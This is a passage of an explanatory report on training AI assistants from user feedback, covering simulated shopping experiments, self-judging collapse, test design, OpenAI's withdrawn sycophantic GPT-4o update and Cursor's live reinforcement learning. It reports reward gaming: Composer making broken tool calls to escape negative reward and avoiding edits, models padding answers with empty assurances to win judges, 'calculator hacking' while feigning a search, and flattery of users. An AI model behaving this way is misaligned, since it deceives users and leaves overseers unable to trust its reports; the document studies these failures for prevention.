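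### How errors compound

Suppose a filter accepts half of all good answers and a fifth of all bad ones, and the assistant gives 100 answers a day. The formula for lesson precision shows what happens if the assistant gets worse while the filter stays the same:

| Good answers | Good lessons | Bad lessons | Lesson precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 8 | 79% |
| 30 | 15 | 14 | 52% |
| 10 | 5 | 18 | 22% |

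In a simple model, an update helps when more than half of its lessons are right and does harm otherwise. Under that assumption, the turning point comes when the assistant answers about 29% of requests well. Each update improves the next day's lessons if the assistant is above that level and worsens them if it is below. Two copies of the same assistant could end up far apart in quality because of a few lessons in the first days.

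Repeated updates can also make the filter worse. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made a model's wrong answers harder for people to recognize, which raises the false accept rate. If the assistant judges its own work, every update changes the filter too. Even with a perfect filter, the assistant's lessons over-represent tasks it already does well, because it succeeds at those most often. Training on these lessons can weaken its other skills.

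### Nightly training in a simulated shop

Kongsilp ran this loop 127 times, for up to a simulated year each. In 115 of the runs, the assistant in the simulated shop was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its base weights stayed fixed, and each night the system trained a small LoRA adapter on the day's lessons and the 150 most recent training examples. Each example was one step of a purchase, such as a search or a click. The assistant usually retried rejected attempts, and successful retries also supplied preference pairs for DPO.

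The test consisted of 50 shopping tasks that the assistant never practised. Its score, from 0 to 100, was the average match between what it bought and what the shopper wanted. In the first experiment, the shopper reacted plainly to the result, and Kongsilp compared five conditions with five runs each, although one self-judging run crashed:

| What chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation between runs |
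|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict, never misread | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| Assistant's own judgment | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Assistant's own judgment, with the user's words | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| No training | 14.2 | 2.2 |

With the true outcome, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. The stated verdict came from a fixed rule that had access to the kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen to give. It produced only 0 to 7 lessons per run, none from a failed attempt. Three of the five runs still reached scores of 54 to 61, while the other two stayed near their starting level.

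Self-judging worked well at first. On day 7, assistants that didn't read the user's words averaged 55, and those that did averaged 45. By day 14, all nine runs scored lower than they had on day 7. Kongsilp then let five self-judging assistants that also read the user's words continue for a year. They peaked at about 52 around day 6, had fallen back to 15 by day 14 and averaged 5 at the end, with three at 0. An assistant that learned from true outcomes finished the year at 61, so nightly training does not have to end in decline.

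These scores mostly measure whether the assistant completed a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually reached the 15-step limit. After 14 days of training with true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the assistant had stopped buying. A subtler skill might take more lessons to learn, and perhaps more wrong lessons before the assistant lost it.

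### When users' reactions choose the lessons

Kongsilp next used the feedback sense, the frozen filter that reads users' reactions, to choose the lessons. With the shopper who reacted plainly, four of the first version's five runs were at 34 to 59 on day 14, and the fifth ended at 6.

For the second version, Kongsilp made the shoppers more realistic, so that some thanked the assistant after it had failed. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of those three, the assistant had learned that night from one, two or three failed attempts after which the shopper had warmly thanked it for trying.

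A few failures could cause a collapse because the filter accepted at most six lessons on the first night. Kongsilp also counted each step separately at this stage, so a failure that ran to the 15-step limit weighed about four times as much as a purchase made in three or four steps. Once an assistant had stopped buying, the only friendly reactions it got came from shoppers who were giving up. In the three collapsed runs, 96–100% of all lessons were failed attempts.

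In the third version, which first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, compared with 63 for runs using the true outcome. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single case of a user politely giving up on the first night. The other four dropped to 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, about as low as self-judging, while the runs with true outcomes still averaged 62.

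Wrong lessons can't easily explain this slower decline, since only 2–10% of the lessons in these four runs came from failed attempts. The assistants collected only about 2 lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when they used the true outcome. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone caused the decline, because runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains in the earlier experiment. But those runs ended on day 14, when these four were also still doing well.

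Repetition is another possible cause. The stored examples cover about 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 lessons a day, the system replaces them in two or three days. At 2 a day, it trains on the same lessons for about three weeks, which could make the model fit them too closely. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome filter to 2 lessons a day. If those assistants also faded, the filter's remaining errors could not be the cause.

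The first night seems to have mattered a lot. Seven of the 20 runs with the feedback sense learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3 on day 14. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest scored at least 28. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of final scores, because all the assistants started at about the same level. But five of the six runs that ended at 0 to 3 used the second version of the filter, which probably kept accepting polite give-ups on later nights, so those nights may also have contributed. Adding one failed attempt to the first night of randomly chosen runs would isolate its effect.

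Across 97 runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the score on day 14, where −1 means that more failures always went with a lower score. Excluding the true-outcome runs, it was −0.61. The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because an assistant that has already collapsed can only produce failed attempts. It also comes mostly from differences between filters. Among the self-judging runs, 17–47% of the lessons were failures, but this share barely distinguished the good runs from the bad ones.

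### Customers who could not see the result

The remaining 12 runs took place in the customer-service simulation. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters trained on airline and retail requests for 30 days, with three runs for each combination of model and filter. The tests also included telecom requests, which the models never trained on. The table shows the share of test tasks completed before and after training.

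| Model and source of lessons | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons from real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
| 1.7B, customers' reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 100% |
| 0.6B, customers' reactions | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 20% |

In the runs that learned from reactions, 80% of the lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. The larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 4%. In one of its runs, success during practice dropped from 17% in the first five days to under 1% in days 21 to 25, while conversations grew from about 15 agent turns to 22. The smaller model lost less, probably because it learned from only about two conversations a day.

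Correct lessons also lowered the overall score, from 23% to 13% for the larger model and from 21% to 13% for the smaller one. About three quarters of these lessons came from airline requests, where the models succeeded most often. Retail scores changed too little to distinguish from chance, but telecom scores fell in all six runs with true outcomes. Kongsilp suggests that learning from success may narrow a model towards what it already does well. However, there were no untrained control runs. The larger model's scores on day 30 with the two filters (13% and 4%) also did not differ significantly, with only three runs per filter.

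In the shop, the true-outcome runs had no retries or preference pairs, which may explain part of their lead over the other filters. Language models played the realistic shoppers and the customers, and the assistants were tiny by current standards. The study is a preprint by a single author, whose company funded it. The code and data are public, so others can check the results and repeat the runs with larger models.

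### Self-judging in larger models

Larger models can also improve and then collapse when they reward themselves. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two sets of training problems, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On a third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every problem, because identical answers always match the most common one.

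*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most common initial answer towards 1, which helps explain both the early gains and their limit. If the model starts out giving the right answer 45% of the time and a particular wrong one 40%, training makes it reliably right, but swapping those figures makes it reliably wrong.

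Freezing the judge doesn't necessarily prevent a collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics by asking a judge whether each answer was correct. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. A frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as the judge. But with two other frozen judges, accuracy peaked and then declined. When self-judged training ran much longer, the model learned to add empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four judges' verdicts did not prevent this collapse either.

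Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar weakness. Training raised the rate at which a judge approved a model's answers from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Kongsilp's filter is less vulnerable to this because it never reads the assistant's answer. But the assistant could still learn to please the user, and the filter would let that approval through.

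*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when models can learn without verified answers. Its explanation focuses on whether the errors in a batch of examples share a component. Errors that point in different directions can largely cancel out, while shared errors add up over repeated updates.

### Comparing ways to keep updates stable

Developers can combine several measures, but few of them keep wrong lessons out:

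| Measure | Effect on wrong lessons | Effect on older skills |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen filter | Stops the filter from drifting, but keeps its existing errors | None |
| Balanced replay | May repeat them | Helps to preserve them |
| Smaller or rarer updates | Weakens or delays them, along with correct ones | Slows forgetting |
| Minimum batch size | Dilutes them if most lessons are correct | Little |
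| Anchor to the base model | Limits how far they can move the model | Helps to preserve them |
| Merging old and new weights | Weakens them, along with correct ones | May help to preserve them |
| Verified outcomes | Exposes some of them | None |

**Replay**, which mixes old examples into the new training data, is the most practical protection against forgetting in large models, according to *MSSR* (2026). The alternatives are to penalize changes to important weights, which requires estimating the importance of billions of them, or to train the new model to imitate the old one, which takes extra computation and storage. Replay only changes the training data, so it also works with LoRA. In *UniMem* (2026), the developer trains on blocks of ten tasks and replaces 10% of each new block's examples (20 in a block of 200) with random ones from all earlier blocks, spread evenly through the training.

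Kongsilp instead replayed the most recent lessons. In the customer-service runs with true outcomes, the replay store held 150 lessons and the models collected about 160, so few dropped out. About 112 of the 150 would have been airline lessons and 38 retail ones. Kongsilp recommends balanced replay, which would give each group equal weight, but did not test it. The store contained no telecom lessons, so balancing could not have replayed any.

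For skills that users rarely exercise, the developer needs examples from elsewhere. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of the original model's public training data with examples generated by the unchanged model. A developer without the original data can use similar text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that even short training on small datasets can cause forgetting. Replaying open web text and adding a KL penalty greatly reduced forgetting, including in training with LoRA, and the model still learned the new task. Both studies used prepared training data. With user feedback, replay can also preserve mistakes, as in Kongsilp's collapsed runs, so a developer should remove bad lessons from the store when they discover them.

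**Lower learning rates** make a model forget less but also learn a new task less thoroughly, as *GeRe* (2025) notes. In its LoRA experiments, replaying general text kept general knowledge fairly stable even at ten times the learning rate. Kongsilp tested self-judging assistants with a lower learning rate that halved every four days. Other assistants got a new adapter every two days while the older ones stayed frozen, with the new adapters either all the same size or each smaller than the last. These designs and the ordinary adapter all scored 46 to 53 on day 7 and 26 to 38 on day 14. Updating less often would delay the damage and leave more time to notice it, but the assistant would still learn the same wrong lessons.

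**A minimum batch size** helps only if the filter is already good. If 90% of lessons are right and errors are independent, an update on a single lesson teaches something wrong 10% of the time. In a batch of five, wrong lessons are in the majority less than 1% of the time. At 63% precision, calculated earlier for the second version of the feedback sense, that rises to 27%. Kongsilp repeated the experiment with that version, waiting for five new lessons before each update and giving long and short attempts equal weight. Two of the five runs still collapsed, compared with three before, but the difference is too small to show that the changes helped.

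How well an anchor limits drift depends on which model it refers to. In Kongsilp's DPO training, the reference was that morning's model, so it moved along with the assistant. Suppose an anchor lets training raise the log-odds of a bad habit by at most 0.5 above the reference. A habit with a probability of 1% can then rise to only 1.6% if the reference is always the base model, but it can reach 92% after 14 nights if the reference is the previous day's model. A fixed reference also needs enough weight. Shafayat and colleagues anchored their model to its starting point with a weight of only 0.001, and it still collapsed. The KL divergence jumped just as accuracy began to fall, so a developer could use it as a warning.

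**Merging** averages the weights of two versions of a model. If the old version has weights θ₁ and the updated one θ₂, the merged model has (1 − w)·θ₁ + w·θ₂. With w at 0.25, the model keeps a quarter of the change in weights, whether that change was helpful or harmful. Its behaviour may not change in the same proportion, so the developer has to test the merged model like any other update. None of the studies described here tested merging on noisy user feedback. The closest comparison is Kongsilp's system, which kept old changes in frozen adapters and added new ones, but this did not stop the decline.

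**Verified outcomes** are better supported, at least for tasks with exact answers. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable in long training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model could raise its judge's scores by praising its own work, so part of the reward came from a rule-based check that praise cannot influence.

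A deployed service could mix in tasks whose results it can check, such as bookings recorded in a database. Checking a random selection of the tasks that users rate would be safest. If every check concerned bookings, the assistant could learn to get bookings right but still learn to please users on other tasks rather than do them correctly. Rentschler and Roberts tested this safeguard only on school mathematics, so a chat service may need to check much more than 1% of tasks.

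Given these risks, a developer might prefer not to update at all. *Position* (2026) argues against this for agents that receive a reward signal after deployment, because ignoring the signal means missing possible improvements indefinitely. That argument is strong if the reward measures success. In Kongsilp's customer-service runs, where the reward mostly measured politeness, the larger model would have done better without training.

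### Storing lessons in memory

An assistant can also learn while its weights stay fixed. *Dejavu* (2025) argues for this approach in robots, because updating the weights during use can cause failures that are hard to trace, whereas fixed weights give consistent behaviour. The robot adds successful attempts to a growing memory and improves by finding useful ones to draw on.

*Learning on the Job* tested this approach on 97 banking tasks. The agent attempted each task four times, each time in a new simulated conversation. After every attempt, it wrote a short rule for what to do in a particular situation. In one version, the agent learned only whether the attempt had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows the average success rate over the four attempts. All versions could search the bank's policy documents.

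| Model | No memory | Success or failure | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Memory also did little damage to existing skills. Of the 13 tasks Mistral Large had solved at least once without memory, it still solved 10 or 11 with memory, a difference small enough to be chance.

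The rules also helped other models. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it used rules collected by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's rules. This makes it less likely that the memory was just storing answers in a form only one model could use. However, the models were tested on the same tasks the rules came from, so the study does not show how well the agents would handle new kinds of request. Each condition also had only one run, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

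All of this feedback was correct. The study relies on other parts of the memory system to handle noise, by ranking rules by how much agents trust them and automatically reconciling conflicts, but it did not test these parts on false feedback. The agent's instructions could even make a false correction harder to remove. The agent must follow verified rules unless it can explain why they don't apply, and it must never weaken them, apart from one exception for similar cases. If a wrong correction became a verified rule, the agent could record a conflict in a separate note but could not fix the rule. In MemoryBench, where the likes could be wrong, some memory systems got much worse as the noise increased.

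Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested false feedback in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*. Their models tried the same question up to 20 times, each time seeing all their earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In one experiment, the feedback was always "correct" or always "incorrect", regardless of the model's answer. AIME 2025 consists of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

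| Feedback | AIME, GPT-5 mini | AIME, o4-mini | GPQA, GPT-5 mini | GPQA, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Always "correct" | 90.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Always "correct", with voting | 93.3% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| Always "incorrect", with voting | 89.7% | 86.7% | 82.8% | 77.8% |

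GPT-5 mini was hardly affected, but o4-mini lost up to 18 points. Tu and colleagues suggest that constant approval makes a model overconfident, while constant rejection prompts it to check its work. Voting, which took the most common answer from the first few attempts, helped most on the science questions when the feedback was always "incorrect", but it did not help o4-mini on the mathematics problems when the feedback was always "correct".

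These results probably understate the harm. The table gives the best of the 20 rounds, and a deployed assistant wouldn't be able to identify that round. Feedback that never changes is easier to disregard than a plausible correction that is occasionally false. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the false feedback could not affect their answers to other questions.

To delete a false lesson from memory, a developer has to find every copy of it. The memory system in *Learning on the Job* merges similar rules and derives general ones from groups of them, so a false rule may survive in another form. Each rule should therefore list the interactions it came from. Removing a lesson from the weights takes more work, because the developer has to restore a version of the model from before the lesson and retrain without it.

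A cautious design would keep new lessons in memory and train the weights only on those that later outcomes confirm. This would limit the damage from a false lesson while the developer waits for evidence, but lessons that nobody can check against outcomes would have to stay in memory.

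## Testing an update before and after release

Replaying old examples, anchoring the model and waiting for confirmed outcomes all make a bad update less likely, but they don't rule one out. The developer therefore has to test each new version before users get it and keep watching it afterwards. The steps usually come in this order:

| Step | What it catches or stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
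| Fixed test set | Lost skills | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Separate score for each domain | A fall in one subject that the average hides | Small falls, if the domain has few test cases |
| Expert reading of samples | Convincing errors and odd behaviour | Rare errors |
| Limited release | Problems with real requests and real tools | Errors that users like, and slow or rare harm |
| Monitoring after full release | Problems that appear at scale or over time | Errors that leave no trace in the monitored signals |
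| Return to the previous version | Further harm from the update | Faults that the previous version shares |

### Tests that the feedback never touches

A fixed test set contains requests whose correct answers someone has verified. The developer must not train on these requests, replay them, or use them to set the filter's threshold or estimate the noise rate. Near-copies of them can still end up in the training data, because many users ask the same thing in slightly different words. The developer can guard against this by taking test requests from users whose feedback never goes into training, and by removing close matches from the training data.

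Such a set is good at detecting lost skills, including those the assistant never practises, such as handling telecom requests in Kongsilp's customer-service simulation. But it can miss false claims planted through ratings, like those in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, unless some of its questions cover the subject of those claims.

A test set also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 candidates each answer 80% of requests correctly, and the developer tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the best candidate will score about 82.4% by luck alone. Testing only the chosen candidate on a second test set gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

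Each specialist domain needs its own score. If 900 test cases are everyday requests and 100 are medical, an update could raise everyday accuracy from 80% to 83% while medical accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. The overall score would still rise, to 80.7%.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the old version answers 80% of requests correctly and the developer wants to notice if the new one manages only 77%. The usual formula for the number of cases per version is

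n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions will appear to differ in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80%. The result is 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 cases per version. Detecting a fall of 10 points would require about 290 cases per version, and detecting a fall of 1 point would require about 25,600.

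This calculation assumes that each version answers an independent sample of cases. If both answer the same cases, the developer usually needs fewer of them, because many cases are easy or hard for both versions. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores. If d is the share of cases that exactly one version gets right, the term in square brackets becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)².

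| Cases that exactly one version gets right | Cases needed to detect a fall from 80% to 77% |
|---|---|
| 33.8% (unrelated errors) | 2,900 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 9% | 780 |
| 5% | 430 |

A nightly update to a small adapter may change few answers, so testing the old and new versions on the same cases, rather than separate ones, can avoid most of the scoring needed to compare them. This works only to the extent that the two versions make the same errors, and it would save no scoring if their errors were unrelated.

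The cases also have to be independent. If a developer writes five questions about each document and the results within a document have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs 2.2 times as many questions (1 + 4 × 0.3).

Specialist domains rarely have this many cases. If each version is tested on a separate sample of 200 cases, a developer can reliably detect a fall of about 12 percentage points. If both versions are tested on the same 200 cases, and exactly one version is right on 9% of them, the smallest fall the developer can reliably detect is about 6 points. One of MemoryBench's academic tests used 50 papers, which were too few to reliably detect even a 10-point difference.

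A new version may be worse than the old one even if a test finds no significant fall in score, because the test may have been too small to detect it. The developer could instead decide in advance on the largest acceptable fall, such as 3 points, and release the update only if the confidence interval excludes any larger fall. If both versions score the same on 780 shared cases, and only one of them is right on 9% of the cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 2.1, so the update would pass.

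### False alarms from repeated checks

A developer who tests ten domains separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one significant difference between two equally good versions, if the tests are independent. An assistant that updates every five hours goes through about 34 versions a week. Testing each in ten domains means 340 tests and about 17 false positives a week, half of which would look like declines in quality.

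Lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5% for each of the ten domains brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but each test then needs about 70% more cases. Alternatively, the developer can repeat a failed test on fresh cases and reject the update only if it fails again. With both tests at the 5% level, the false alarm rate drops to 0.25%, but 36% of real 3-point falls would get through instead of 20%.

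Checking a live comparison while the data are still arriving causes the same problem. If a developer checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false finding is about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. To keep the overall rate at 5% with five planned checks, each check needs a significance threshold of about 1.6%.

Frequent updates can also make an assistant worse too gradually for any single test to detect. An update that lowers accuracy by half a point will usually pass a test designed to detect a 3-point drop, but 20 such updates in a row would lower accuracy by 10 points. The developer should therefore compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

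### What experts can find in a sample

An accuracy score treats all errors alike, whereas an expert reader can say which ones matter. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, describe how Adobe did this for an assistant that answers questions about its business data platform. More than half of an early version's answers contained errors, but customers did not seem to notice that many. The researchers therefore graded errors by how they affect the user:

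| Severity | What the user experiences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong | A convincing invented explanation |
| 1 | The answer looks wrong, and the user can't fix it | A general error message |
| 2 | The answer looks wrong, but the user can recover | A misunderstood question that works after rephrasing |

Severity 0 errors are the most serious because they destroy trust when users eventually discover them. They are also the most likely to pass a filter that relies on users' reactions, so a developer whose assistant learns from feedback should report the rate of these errors separately.

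At Adobe, trained non-experts labelled large numbers of past interactions, with several people on each task. Engineers who knew how the assistant worked then studied samples of the errors and decided what to change. In one case, the assistant had been answering questions outside its subject, so they added a classifier to reject them. The classifier also rejected some legitimate questions. The engineers couldn't quickly make it more precise, so they let users override a rejection, which reduced the error from severity 1 to severity 2. An accuracy score for the model would not have shown this improvement, because the classifier was no more accurate than before.

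Customers' ratings could not have replaced this work, because customers had reacted to only 24% of interactions and one person had supplied about 30% of all the feedback. However, Maharaj and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the error rates they give to show progress are illustrative rather than measured.

Reviewers who read a random sample of answers can miss rare errors. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a reviewer who reads 300 has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. Random samples are especially likely to miss problems when a model has learned to treat susceptible users differently.

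### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experts and users disagreed about a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's checks.

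OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, one of which added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Neither account reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the case doesn't show that the ratings alone caused the problem.

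Before release, the offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call".

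*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with current and former employees. Users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

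The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to act, and it first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) because this was quick. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is expert judgment. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. In its first account, it had said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

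### Why an A/B test of approval missed the fault

Random assignment lets a developer conclude that the new version caused a difference in approval. It can't show that the approved answers were better.

An A/B test that compares approval rates can favor a less accurate update. Suppose users approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the old version is right 80% of the time, its approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. The new version is right only 75% of the time, but it flatters users, who then approve 80% of its wrong answers. Its approval rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 87.5%. With about 670 ratings per version, the test would usually find a significant advantage for the new version, and testing with more users would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

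The problem is greater if the developer also trained the new version on approval. Training then favours whatever raises approval, including flattery, and the higher approval counts as success in the A/B test. Return visits can mislead in the same way, because people may come back for the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it is a reason not to treat frequent visits as proof of quality.

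An A/B test can catch such errors if it measures something other than approval. The developer could draw random answers from both groups and have experts grade them without knowing which version produced them. In the example above, the experts would need to grade about 1,100 answers per version to reliably detect the fall from 80% to 75%. That costs far more than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helps explain why a developer might prefer the ratings.

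### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an A/B test of this kind. The company measured how often sycophancy occurred in a random sample of answers to real users. In early results, the rate was lower with the main GPT-5 model than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052.

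OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the graders used for testing resembled the one used for training, the model may partly have learned to avoid what the training grader penalizes. Human ratings of some of the answers would help show whether it did.

After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI made the model warmer because users had found it too formal, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes this announcement and complains that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers. One complaint can't refute the tests, but it shows that a sycophancy score may miss some of what users find flattering. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that answers falling short of the desired behaviour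 had become 65–80% less common.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer method for testing a model on realistic conversations before anyone uses it. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. Other models then check these answers for bad behaviour. The method avoids a weakness of artificial tests, which models can often recognize. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional test cases.

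*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers compared replaying conversations with testing on difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

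The method did much worse at forecasting exact rates for GPT-5.4. Overall, it was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which they expect to be able to reduce.

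Sycophancy was not among the 20 behaviours. The closest was encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance on the assistant. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall slightly, from the previous model's 12.6 cases per 100,000 answers to 10.6, but it actually rose to 32.1. The method also replaces only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a new model influence each other over weeks. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

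### Cursor's live training

Cursor releases updates far more often than OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and has less time to study each one. Its two accounts describe reinforcement learning from live use, first for code completion and then for a coding agent. All the performance figures are the company's own, and neither account gives the number of users in its comparison or a margin of error.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the completion model, which suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

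0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

This training, with an update cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the same amount of use, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which interrupt people's work.

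Acceptance rates can still be misleading. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to measure how many of the suggested characters programmers accepted and kept.

Cursor releases a new version of its coding agent, Composer, every five hours. Before each release, it runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant drops in performance (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, 2026). In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. An edit staying in the code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs up, though an edit with an unnoticed bug may also stay.

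Cursor's model Composer twice learned to exploit its reward. In one case, the exploit involved the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A filter that abstains could create the same problem. If it excludes a certain kind of interaction from training, the model may learn to produce that kind of interaction on tasks where it is likely to fail.

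The second exploit was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking a question is often sensible, but this reward kept favoring questions even when the model rarely edited anything. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

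Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in live training, because real users want to finish their work and will react badly. The argument is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the user without a result, but less convincing for behaviour that users enjoy, as the GPT-4o update showed.

### Monitoring an update and withdrawing it

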